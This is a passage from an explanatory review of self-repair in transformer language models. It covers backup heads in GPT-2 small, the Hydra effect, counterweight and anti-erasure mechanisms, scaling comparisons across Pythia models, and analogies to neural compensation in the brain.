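Gong and colleagues tested the procedure on GPT-2 small with 96 sentences, repeating the test on four random samples. They used zero ablation, supplied the three name movers as the primary heads and ranked the other 141. They then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen backup from Wang and colleagues' list ranked above a randomly chosen head not on it. A random ranking would give a probability of 0.5.

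Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941. Ablating heads one at a time in the intact model reached 0.603, and the best other standard method using only the intact model reached 0.665. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers gave 0.758. A version that counted only interactions with one name mover at a time reached 0.927, so interactions involving several name movers at once seem to matter little here.

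The ranking was less accurate at the top. Only four of the eight backups were among the first eight heads, and six were among the first 20. Ranking heads by how much they attended to the right name in the intact model did slightly better overall, at 0.96. This method needs no ablation, but a researcher has to know in advance what a name mover attends to.

The test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues had found the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without removing anything. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and can copy it, but contribute little in the intact model. They found five, three of them on the original list, and conditional co-ablation scored 0.983.

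The first of two further controls tests whether removing any important heads would make the same backups stand out. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, the damage their removal caused and how far it shifted the output. With these sets as the primary heads, the average score fell to about 0.40, which is worse than guessing. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

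The other explanation is that normalisation rescales the remaining contributions when a head is removed. Gong and colleagues repeated the ablations with the scaling factors fixed at their values from the intact run. The backups kept about 81% of their growth in importance, so rescaling explains only a small part of it. The average for the other heads fell from roughly zero to below zero, which raised the score to 0.983.

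### How much of the loss the backups make up

In the intact model, the average margin for the right name was 2.57, or odds of about 13 to 1. Removing the name movers lowered it by 11%, to 2.29, or about 10 to 1. Wang and colleagues found a 5% fall using other sentences and mean ablation. Inside the model, the direct contributions to the margin changed much more.

| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
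|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Margin, including contributions from other components | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The backups' contribution roughly tripled. Head 10.6's, for example, rose from 0.07 to 0.21. But of the points that the heads regained, the backups supplied only about 1.1, and the other 133 heads supplied about 1.2. Some of that 1.2 came from the two negative name movers, which opposed the right name less once the name movers stopped promoting it. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, attribute 39% of the self-repair on this task to the negative name movers.

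The model depends more on the backup heads when the name movers are ablated. Ablating the name movers alone reduced the margin by 0.28 points, and ablating the backups alone reduced it by 0.30. Ablating both groups reduced it by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the 0.67 total from ablating the eleven heads individually. For random sets of the same size, the joint reduction was about equal to the sum of the individual reductions.

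Even then, a margin of about 1.27 remained and the model still got 71% of the sentences right. So some heads outside Wang and colleagues' list either also help after the damage or were already contributing enough to keep the right name ahead in most sentences.

Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while fixing the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that the backups could not respond. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57 points, with a standard deviation of 0.09 across the four samples. The loss is smaller than the 1.1 points the backups had added, probably in part because other heads could still respond.

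Freezing eight random heads caused an average loss of 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.37, so a loss of 0.57 is not unusual for a random set. Freezing the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest caused a loss of 0.90. Another method chose heads whose activity rose and fell with that of the name movers. Freezing its top eight caused a loss of 1.97, although only three of them were known backups. A large loss therefore shows that the frozen heads matter in the damaged model, but not that they are the backups.

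### Whether the backups count as true recruitment

The backup heads in GPT-2 small provide all three kinds of evidence on the checklist for recruitment in a brain, though the first kind needs some qualification.

The backups contributed 0.57 even before the name movers were removed, more than a fifth of what the name movers contributed, and they contributed more afterward. They already played a small part in this task, and to that extent they are closer to neural reserve than to neural compensation.

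Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot have changed their output when the name movers were removed, because they run in parallel with two of the name movers and before the third. Removing the name movers can raise these two heads' direct contribution only through the final normalisation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) leaves both out of its analysis of how this circuit responds to a change in the name movers, because they sit in the same layer as the heads being changed.

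The backup heads contribute causally to the model's performance. Ablating them lowered performance by 0.30 in the intact model. After the name movers had been removed, ablating the backups lowered it by another 1.02, more than three times as much.

When Gong and colleagues prevented the backup heads from responding, the margin fell. The response therefore helped the model on this task and was not just extra activity that accompanied the damage.

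The backups also become gradually more important as damage to the name movers increases. Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output in steps of a quarter and measured the average drop in performance from ablating one backup head at each step. The drop grew almost linearly, from 0.047 with the name movers intact to 0.104 with them gone, with no threshold at which the backups switched on. The drop from ablating random heads did not grow.

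*Attempted and Successful Compensation in Preclinical and Early Manifest Neurodegeneration* describes criteria by the researchers Dennis and Cabeza for when increased brain activity counts as an attempt at compensation. The activity should first rise and then fall as neural decline progresses. GPT-2 small shows a counterpart to the rise but not to the fall. There is no reason to expect a fall, because Gong and colleagues damaged only the name movers, whereas a disease that spreads through the brain may also reach the areas that are compensating.

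Passing the checklist does not show why the backups contribute more when the name movers are removed. McDougall and colleagues found that the name movers' output makes the backups attend less to the name, so the backups attend to it more when that output is gone. Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that most of the later heads in this circuit already counteract the name movers' signal in the intact model, and counteract it less when it weakens.

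### Weaker results on other tasks and models

Researchers had documented only GPT-2 small's backups for this task well enough to check a method's results against them. To test conditional co-ablation more widely, Gong and colleagues measured repair directly. After removing a set of primary heads, they froze each remaining head in turn and recorded how much worse the model did. They then checked whether freezing the heads with the highest conditional co-ablation scores did the most harm, using different texts for the scores and the freezing tests.

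They did this in GPT-2 small for four kinds of primary head: the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, heads that detect repeated tokens, and induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. They used three forms of text for each kind, giving 12 cases. The rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was positive in 11 of them but averaged only 0.123, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.047 to 0.201.

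The agreement was highest for the name movers, at 0.204, and almost absent for the heads that detect repeated tokens, at 0.030. So even on the task where the procedure recovers the known backups well, its ranking of all the heads is a poor guide to how much repair each one does. Most heads probably do very little, which would make their order hard to predict, but the result gives no reason to trust the score as a measure of repair in an unfamiliar circuit.

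The last test covered eight other models, with between 160 million and 8 billion parameters. In each, Gong and colleagues removed the four strongest induction heads and ten more heads selected by conditional co-ablation, then measured how much worse the model became at continuing repeated sequences. In all eight models, the damage was greater than with ten random heads. In five of the eight, it was also greater than with the model's next-strongest induction heads, a harder comparison because those heads would be expected to matter for this task anyway.

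Conditional co-ablation also beat the simplest method, which ablates heads one at a time in the intact model, in only five of the eight. On average, the best gradient-based method did slightly more damage than conditional co-ablation. Total damage is also an indirect test of whether a head is a backup, because a head that was important from the start would add to the damage just as a backup would. These results therefore do not show that the selected heads had taken over any work from the removed heads.

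## How much function is restored in larger models and ordinary text

The name task is a narrow test because it uses one kind of sentence and a model with only 144 heads. Researchers have measured self-repair in other settings by removing whole layers from a larger model, removing single heads while models process ordinary text, and comparing models of different sizes after equal damage.

### Removing whole layers from a model with 7 billion parameters

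McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements, each cut off just before the fact. One prompt is about the sport Honus Wagner plays, and the next word should be "baseball". For each prompt, they tracked the logit of the token that the intact model rated most likely.

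They ablated every attention layer in turn, which removes all of its heads at once, and then every MLP layer. After each ablation they measured the direct effects of the later layers again and added up the changes:

compensatory effect = sum over later layers of (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

If the ablated layer had contributed 2 points to the logit, and the later layers together contributed 1.4 points more once it was gone, the compensatory effect would be 1.4 points, or 70% of the lost contribution.

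In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Several later MLP layers that had been lowering the token's logit also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

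For each attention layer, McGrath and colleagues also fitted a straight line relating the direct effect on each prompt to the compensatory effect. The slope shows how much the later layers restore for each point lost, while the variance explained shows how closely the prompts follow the line, whatever its slope. If the later layers always restored exactly a tenth of the loss, the line would explain 100% of the variance, but the repair would be of little use.

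Variance explained peaked at 92% at layer 23. The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, so compensation there was incomplete. At layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLP layers that opposed the token less, and very little came from other attention layers. Early layers showed no such relation because they contribute almost nothing to the token directly, and the last layers have few layers after them to respond.

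GPT-2 small did better on the name task. Based on figures from Gong and colleagues, it restored 89% of the direct contribution lost when its name movers were removed. But removing all the heads in a layer does much more damage than removing three heads with the same job, because a layer contains many heads that do different jobs.

### Removing single heads from models reading ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda removed one head at a time and used a much wider range of text. They define self-repair as:

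self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

The head described earlier has a direct effect of 0.5, and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, so its self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If nothing responded to the ablation, the two changes would be equal and self-repair would be zero. A negative result for a head that supported the right token means that later components do worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda count as breakage. Their formula includes the effect of the final normalisation, which McGrath and colleagues held fixed.

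Rushing and Nanda applied resample ablation to each head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens from The Pile, its training dataset. They ran similar tests on other Pythia models, GPT-2 models and Llama-7B. In every family, the loss of many heads in the later layers was partly repaired. On average, removing one of these heads still lowered the correct token's logit slightly but noticeably.

Most heads matter for only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda avoided measuring noise by comparing heads on the 2% of tokens where each had its largest direct effect. They found that even on these tokens, the amount of repair varied too much between heads to fit a simple rule, such as all late heads being repaired by 70%. McGrath and colleagues' 70% is an average for whole layers on factual prompts, and it does not predict what will happen when a particular head fails.

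Repair also varied from token to token for the same head. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two heads were clearly repaired on average, but on individual tokens the repair was often far smaller or far larger than the head's contribution. When repair exceeds the loss, the model gives the correct token a higher logit without the head than with it. A third head had large direct effects on some tokens, but these barely predicted how much the logit would change when the head was removed. Rushing and Nanda suggest that later components may repair this head almost completely.

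People with similar brain lesions also differ widely in how well they cope. Even a single language model can vary from one word to the next in how well it compensates for the same damage.

Rushing and Nanda warn against expressing repair as a percentage of the direct effect. If a head contributes only 0.01 to a token's logit, and the logit happens to rise by 0.2 when the head is removed, self-repair is 0.21, or 2,100% of the direct effect. A few such tokens can distort an average. When Rushing and Nanda estimated how much of the direct effect the final normalisation restores by itself, they counted values below 0% as 0% and values above 100% as 100%, and got an average of about 30%.

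They point out that this average could also arise if normalisation replaced the whole contribution on about 30% of tokens and none of it on the rest. This matters to anyone relying on repair, because most predictions would then have no protection, whereas a 30% repair on every token would leave every prediction somewhat weaker than before.

The formula also covers only direct effects, so it cannot show whether a model makes up for the loss of a head that works mainly by passing information to later heads. Ahmad and colleagues add that the usual way of measuring direct effects is less accurate in layers further from the output. They think this is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers.

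Ahmad and colleagues instead measured changes in the final answer. They asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that accounted for much of the verdict, then replaced those neurons' activations with the ones produced by a matching statement with the opposite answer. This reduced the margin for the right verdict by 53% to 57%, even though all later components could still adjust. The test is harsher than ablation because it adds evidence for the wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one.

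### Whether models repair their ability to copy

Rushing and Nanda report an anecdotal impression that two kinds of attention head did not seem to be repaired. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one. Induction heads use the output of previous-token heads to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raise the logit of the token that followed it. If a text has already mentioned Honus Wagner, these heads help the model predict "Wagner" after the next "Honus". Rushing and Nanda suggest that models may need these abilities on almost any text and so have heads dedicated to them.

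On the name task, Gong and colleagues found that removing the induction heads from GPT-2 small lowered its margin for the right name by 1.34 points, more than half of the original 2.57. Removing the S-inhibition heads, which direct the name movers' attention, lowered it by 1.31. Removing the name movers, which write the answer, lowered it by only 0.28. The backup heads could replace the name movers, but not the information the name movers depend on.

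Tests of copying itself give more mixed results. In an experiment described in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), GPT-2 small read a block of random tokens twice in a row. Because the tokens were random, only copying could help the model predict the second block. Ablating five known induction heads removed 60.8% of this ability. Ablating a group of 30 heads in which the induction heads were concentrated removed 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for matched random groups. The roughly 39% that survived the first ablation therefore depended mostly on other heads in the group, which did little when ablated individually. The result for the whole group held in six models, the largest of which was Pythia-2.8B.

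A similar experiment in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed only the strongest induction head from each of several small models. Copying became significantly worse in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 models.

Copying in GPT-2 therefore has more redundancy than Rushing and Nanda's remark suggests, while some other small models depend noticeably on a single head. But this redundancy may not be self-repair, because the other heads in the group of 30 may have kept copying just as they did before, which would resemble neural reserve more than neural compensation. To tell the difference, researchers would have to measure whether those heads contributed more after the five induction heads were removed.

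### Equal damage in models of different sizes

Cognitive reserve researchers would like to compare people with exactly the same amount of brain damage. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) made nearly that comparison between language models. They gave the name task to six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order.

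In each model, Gupta and colleagues identified the heads that retrieve the right name and ranked them by direct contribution. They switched the heads off in that order, turning the last one down only partly where necessary, until each model had lost about the same amount of direct contribution. They chose how much to switch off using one set of sentences and measured the effect on 2,000 new ones.

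| Model | Direct contribution lost | Fall in margin | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

A negative fall means the margin grew. The three smaller models restored slightly more than they had lost, and the three larger ones restored less than half. An earlier comparison at a loss of 0.5 points gave a similar result. The smallest model's margin ended about 0.05 points higher than before the damage, while the largest model's margin fell by about 0.38.

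Before the damage, all six models rated the right name above the wrong one at least 99% of the time, with average margins between 3.95 and 5.05, so the larger models did not start out worse at the task. Pythia-12B also had more heads that met the criterion for retrieving names, 389 compared with 98 in Pythia-410M. Having more heads, which looked like a counterpart to greater brain reserve, did not bring more compensation here. One reason is that the smallest model had much stronger counterweights, which are heads that already worked against the right name and could do so less after the damage.

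Backup heads still helped in the larger models. Gupta and colleagues took the heads whose contributions rose most after the damage and held them at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond. This made the damage worse in all six models. In Pythia-12B the margin fell by a further 0.30 points, even though the direct contributions of all the remaining heads, excluding the counterweights, had changed by a net total of only 0.07. Some heads' responses may have cancelled out the help from others. One head accounted for 90% of the helpful response in Pythia-1B, while it took 34 heads to reach that share in Pythia-12B.

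Developers often compress models to make them cheaper to run, whereas they do not normally delete individual heads. One compression method, quantisation, stores each weight with less precision. Gupta and colleagues reduced the weights of the name-retrieving heads to 4 bits, which damages the heads but leaves them running. The share of the lost direct contribution that showed up as a smaller margin was 55% in Pythia-410M and 91% in Pythia-12B. In the OPT family, it rose from 41% in a model with 125 million parameters to 98% in one with 6.7 billion. A test on a small model can therefore make compression look safer than it would be in a larger one.

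Another method, pruning, removes parts of the model altogether. Gupta and colleagues removed half of the heads in each model, excluding the counterweights. When the removed heads included many of the main name-retrieving heads, the models still repaired some of the loss, though larger models repaired less. Average repair was close to zero when heads were removed at random. A likely reason is that pruning half the heads also removes many that would have compensated. Compression that also damaged the counterweights could leave even less repair.

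The 32% restored by Pythia-6.9B cannot be compared directly with the 70% that McGrath and colleagues found in a model of almost the same size, because the two studies differ in the task, the kind of ablation, the parts removed and the way of calculating repair. The Pythia result is stronger evidence about the effect of size because the models had the same training data and lost similar amounts under ablation. But it covers only one kind of sentence and one trained model of each size. The same models trained from different random starting points might show a less regular decline.

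Pythia-12B, released in 2023, is the largest model in which any of these studies measured repair after removing components. No one appears to have published such measurements for the largest models of 2025 and 2026. We can't infer how well those models repair themselves from a trend that ends at 12 billion parameters, but the trend gives no reason to expect larger models to do it better.

### Damaged prompts in newer models

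Researchers have tested some newer models for a different kind of recovery, in which the model is intact but its prompt is damaged. This is like a person with a healthy brain reading a smudged page. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-32B (2025) and Gemma-4-31B (2026).

Garg and Beck used up to 500 questions from each of three sets, on science, common sense and reading comprehension. They deleted words, replaced them with words such as "the" and "of", scrambled the letters inside them, or inserted irrelevant sentences. They left the answer choices intact, and in the reading passages they protected the words that gave the answer. The damage ranged from 10% to 100% of the text that could be changed.

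Accuracy fell as damage to the text increased. Deleting and replacing words did the most harm, misspellings did less, and irrelevant sentences did the least. Accuracy fell more on reading comprehension than on the other two tasks. The multiple-choice results are hard to interpret as recovery, because a model that can't understand the question may still pick the most plausible answer from general knowledge.

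A wrong answer to a damaged prompt may look the same as a right one, so Garg and Beck trained a simple classifier to predict failures from the model's activations after its first layer, before the model began its answer. Flagging the 10% of prompts that the classifier rated riskiest caught between 16% and 33% of the failures, depending on the model, compared with about 10% for flagging at random. The classifier is useful for deciding which answers to check, but it misses most failures.

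To study recovery without the influence of general knowledge, Garg and Beck trained small transformers with no MLP layers to continue number sequences, such as one that starts at 12787 and falls by 30 each time. The main model had ten layers of eight heads and saw only undamaged sequences in training. Garg and Beck then replaced some of the numbers with zeros, always leaving the last one intact, and had the model predict the next number. Accuracy fell from 99.9% on undamaged sequences to 94.9% with 10% of the numbers replaced, 67.0% with 30% and 22.6% with 50%.

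The spare information here is in the sequence itself, because any two intact neighbours still show that it falls by 30 when other numbers are missing. To see where the model used this information, Garg and Beck ran it on a damaged sequence and replaced its activations at selected positions with those from the undamaged version. In the first layer, replacing activations at a damaged position changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as replacing them at an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, the intact positions mattered more, and in the last layers almost all of the effect was at the final position, where the model makes its prediction. The larger language models showed the same shift at different depths.

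Further training improved recovery. The original ten-layer model could answer half of the sequences correctly with about 40% of the numbers replaced. After extra training on sequences with half of their numbers replaced, it reached the same accuracy with 90% replaced, and it still answered 99.7% of undamaged sequences correctly. Training on sequences with 90% replaced was less successful and reduced accuracy on undamaged sequences to 60%.

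Garg and Beck also tested whether recovery depended on particular heads in the ten-layer model. They disabled four, six or all eight heads in one layer at a time by making them attend equally to every position up to the current one. With 30% of the numbers replaced, accuracy averaged over the ten layers tested was 68.3% with four heads disabled, 65.3% with six and 65.0% with all eight, compared with 67.0% with none disabled. If disabling one particular layer had reduced accuracy to zero and disabling the others had changed nothing, the average would have been about 60%.

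No single layer's attention pattern was therefore essential. However, the disabled heads still passed on an average of the earlier positions. Garg and Beck did not disable heads in several layers at once or measure whether other heads contributed more. They also ran this test only on the arithmetic model, so we don't know whether a model with 32 billion parameters could still function if its prompt and its heads were damaged at the same time.

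## Whether compensation is recruited or merely released

When the name movers in GPT-2 small are removed, the backup heads contribute more to the correct answer. The model may be recruiting the backups to do work they did not do before, or the name movers may have been suppressing other components all along, so that removing them only releases what was already there. The difference matters because released compensation can keep a logit high without replacing the lost function. Some repair doesn't even require a later component to respond.

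### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Write S for the size by which the final normalisation divides the stream in the intact model, and S′ for its value after researchers ablate a head. If no later component responds, Rushing and Nanda show that:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

The first term is the change from rescaling the original logit, and the second is the head's lost contribution, rescaled by the same factor. Suppose S/S′ is 1.02, the logit is 15, and ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5. The first term adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21, so a 2% change in the size of the stream offsets 0.29 of the 0.5 points lost.

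This works only if the ablation shrinks the stream. It usually does, because components that favour the same token push the stream in similar directions, and a replacement output is unlikely to point the same way. Rushing and Nanda tested a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it had the largest direct effect. The stream shrank on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. Pythia runs its attention heads and MLP layer in parallel, so only the normalisation comes after a last-layer head, and it must account for all of that head's repair.

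Rescaling multiplies every logit by the same factor, so it cannot change which token the model ranks first. It only makes the model more confident in whichever token the remaining components favour. If that token is 10 points ahead, a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 to its lead, whether the token is right or wrong.

### Components that stop cancelling

A later component may partly cancel what an earlier one wrote, which researchers call erasure. When an ablation removes the earlier output, the later component has less to cancel and stops subtracting, an effect Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. This happens only if the later component responds to the earlier one. If a third component drives both, ablating the earlier one leaves the cancellation in place.

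In their example, an early component adds x to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7x. Removing the early component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and self-repair is 0.7x. The table compares this case, with x equal to 1, to an invented case in which a previously silent backup replaces 70% of the removed component's contribution.

| Contribution to the right token's logit | Counterweight: intact | Counterweight: primary ablated | Backup: intact | Backup: primary ablated |
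|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary component | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Later component | −0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Total from the pair | 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Fall in logit | | 0.3 | | 0.3 |
| Self-repair | | 0.7 | | 0.7 |

The logit falls by the same amount in both cases, and the self-repair is the same. But the pair with the backup still supplies 0.7 points after the damage, while the pair with the counterweight supplies nothing. Self-repair of 70% can therefore mean that the function survived or that it disappeared.

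At layer 23 of the Chinchilla model, where compensation was most regular, almost all of it came from MLP layers opposing the token less. An opposing component stronger than the one it opposes would also explain why the smallest Pythia models did better on the name task after damage.

Rushing and Nanda traced some anti-erasure to individual neurons. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and, for each token, found the neuron in that layer that repaired the most. Before the ablation, that neuron had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and afterward it lowered it less, even though the layer as a whole usually raised it. In Llama-7B, a single neuron among the last layer's 11,008 restored at least 10% of an ablated head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases where the head mattered most, though the neuron could differ from token to token.

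No fixed group of neurons produced this effect. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda also estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer change slightly after an ablation, some helping and others hurting, so a few strong erasure neurons explain only part of the effect.

Attention heads can also erase. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing (2023), in *All's Fair in Love and Love*, define copy suppression as a head lowering the logit of a token that earlier layers predict and that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, such a head would lower the logit of "love". They found that copy suppression explains 76.9% of the behaviour of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, and that head 11.10 also does it, to a lesser extent.

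These are the two heads that lower the right name's logit in the name task. "Mary" has already appeared in the sentence and the name movers are predicting it again, which meets both conditions for suppression. Without the name movers, the prediction is weaker, so the two heads suppress it less. This repair depends on a rule that head 10.7 applies to ordinary text, so it needs no mechanism for detecting damage.

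### An ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most self-repair is release of this kind. Their main evidence comes from the true-or-false task described earlier. In each of four models, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carry about half of the verdict. Every statement has a partner that differs only in the fact it asserts, such as a false version of a true statement.

An ablation sets a core neuron's activation to some value v. Let m be the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two partners, and let Δ be its activation on the partner minus its activation on the statement being tested. Then:

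dose = 2 × (m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged. At 0, the activation is the same for both statements, and at −1 it equals the neuron's activation on the partner statement.

Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 1 on a true statement and 5 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 3.

| Activation set to | Dose for the true statement | Dose for the false statement |
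|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

Zero ablation, in the last row, gives the neuron a stronger "true" signal than the model normally produces, because low activations represent "true" here. The ablation is meant to remove the neuron's signal, but it strengthens the signal for the true statement and more than reverses it for the false one.

Other ablations can give uneven doses. Mean ablation gives an average dose near 0 if the reference set is balanced, but individual doses can be large when the two partners' activations are close together, and one reached 5.1. Resample ablation changes the signal little when the replacement comes from a statement of the same kind, but nearly reverses it when the replacement comes from the opposite kind. Uneven doses may explain some of the variation other researchers have found in self-repair.

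To see how later parts of the model respond, Ahmad and colleagues hold the core at a chosen dose and give one later unit the activation it would have on the partner statement at the matching dose. The resulting fall in the margin for the right verdict is the unit's contribution, E. A positive E means that the unit supports the verdict, and a negative E means that it opposes it. They propose that E follows a straight line:

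E = own + gamma × dose

The term "own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal, and gamma is how strongly it responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative gamma a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. A unit with a positive gamma is a relay, which passes the signal on.

One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has an own term of about −1.8 and a gamma of about −1.16. The line gives a contribution of about −2.95 at a dose of 1, close to the measured −2.9, and −1.8 at a dose of 0. Removing the core's signal therefore restores more than a point of margin, although the neuron still pushes against the right verdict.

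If the core's signal is reversed rather than removed, some counterweights support the original verdict, because they push against the core whichever way it points. In Gemma-2-9B-it, Ahmad and colleagues reversed the core and then overrode one such neuron, which reduced the remaining margin by 31% on true statements and 22% on false ones. A component can therefore help a damaged model even if it worked against the right answer in the intact one.

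### How well the line fits

Ahmad and colleagues chose the later units by their weights alone, looking for outputs that raise or lower the logits of words about truth and falsity. They found 81 such units that the core could affect. They counted a unit as following the line if its gamma differed reliably from zero, and 68 units met this criterion, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. The criterion shows that a unit responds to the core, but not that the response is linear.

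Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether the contributions changed linearly with dose. They fitted lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at these new doses, depending on the model, with a typical error of 9% of a unit's range.

However, the new doses lay between the old ones, so any smooth curve would have fitted them well. Joining neighbouring measurements fitted about four times better than the straight line, and a quadratic curve about six times better. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses levelled off and the straight line usually failed. The evidence supports a gradual response within the normal range of activations, and a straight line describes that response roughly.

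The weights give some independent support. A later unit tends to have a larger gamma the more closely the directions it reads match the direction a core neuron writes in, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. But this match predicts the unit's contribution in the intact model about equally well, and it cannot predict whether the unit will be a counterweight or a relay.

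Ahmad and colleagues then tried the name task in GPT-2 small. They used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and swapped the two names in 300 pairs of sentences. Seven of the ten later heads they examined followed the line, all with negative gammas. Head 10.7, the copy suppressor, had the most negative gamma at −0.89, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.13.

Head 11.10 at first had a curved response, but it followed a straight line once Ahmad and colleagues included head 10.7 in the core, which suggests that 11.10 responds to the name movers mostly through 10.7. The count of seven is less secure, because when they refitted the lines without the intact model's data, two of the later heads no longer qualified, and a head in an earlier layer qualified even though the core cannot affect it.

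All of this evidence comes from one true-or-false task and one name task, each with a single-token answer. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the line describes repair in longer generated text or recovery after researchers interfere with a model's refusals.

### Adjacent layers that write against each other

Counterweights may be part of a much wider pattern. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, it averaged about −0.2 for adjacent layers. It was not negative on average for layers further apart.

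They then varied how much of a layer's output reached the next layer. The next layer opposed the output more when they doubled it and less when they reduced it, and the relationship was nearly linear. When they removed the output altogether, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, which looks like compensation.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer outputs several possible meanings and the next layer removes the wrong ones. In "1,808,202", for example, one layer might represent "202" as part of a number in the hundreds, thousands or millions, and the next might remove the first two possibilities. They did not test this idea directly, but they found that the next layer almost completely cancels some of the main directions in the previous layer's output and reinforces others, which they take as evidence that the correction is selective.

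Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, offer a more mechanical explanation. In many current models, each MLP neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream and multiplies them. One of them, the gate, first passes through a function such as SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative numbers close to zero, but not all the way. SiLU turns −1 into −0.27, so a supposedly closed gate still lets through a small signal with its sign reversed.

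Suppose a neuron reads a strength of 2 along some direction and writes along the same direction. If its gate reading is 2, which SiLU turns into 1.76, the neuron adds about 3.5. If the gate reading is −1, it subtracts about 0.54. In the ten gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan examined, between 62% and 83% of gates were closed, and more than half of the neurons in the middle layers wrote roughly along the direction they read. Together, these small subtractions shrink most of what the layer receives. On average, the next MLP layer subtracts 15% to 46% of a direction's size, although it amplifies between a fifth and a third of directions.

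If the next layer were correcting particular mistakes, it should oppose what the previous layer has just written more than it opposes unrelated material. Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested this by comparing the previous layer's output with its output at another token. In all ten models, the next MLP layer opposed the other token's output slightly more. The mixture of cancelled and reinforced directions was also similar for the other token's output, so it is not evidence of selective correction.

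They tested the cause by training Qwen2.5-0.5B further while gradually removing the negative part of its gate function. The average similarity between adjacent layers rose from −0.184 to 0.021, but ended at −0.170 in a copy that received the same training with its gates unchanged. Results were similar for Llama-3.2-1B. Removing the negative part made both models worse at predicting text, at least after this amount of training.

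This is good evidence that leaking gates cause the cancellation in those two models. It does not rule out selective correction of particular features, because Dam and Gopalakrishnan compared whole outputs and random directions. It also makes the apparent compensation in Patrawala and colleagues' experiment less surprising. A layer also writes a little along the previous layer's output for other reasons. Normally the cancellation outweighs this reinforcement, but removing the previous output removes the cancellation and leaves only the reinforcement.

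An ablation anywhere in a gated model could therefore produce some self-repair simply because the next MLP layer has less to shrink. This cannot fully explain self-repair in GPT-2 small, which has no gated MLP layers and whose backup heads respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. Ablating the same heads in the altered Qwen model and its unaltered copy would show how much self-repair depends on leaking gates.

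### Why estimates for normalisation differ

Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation makes up about 30% of a head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explains at most 4.5% of the change in the counterweights they checked. These figures measure shares of different things, so they need not conflict.

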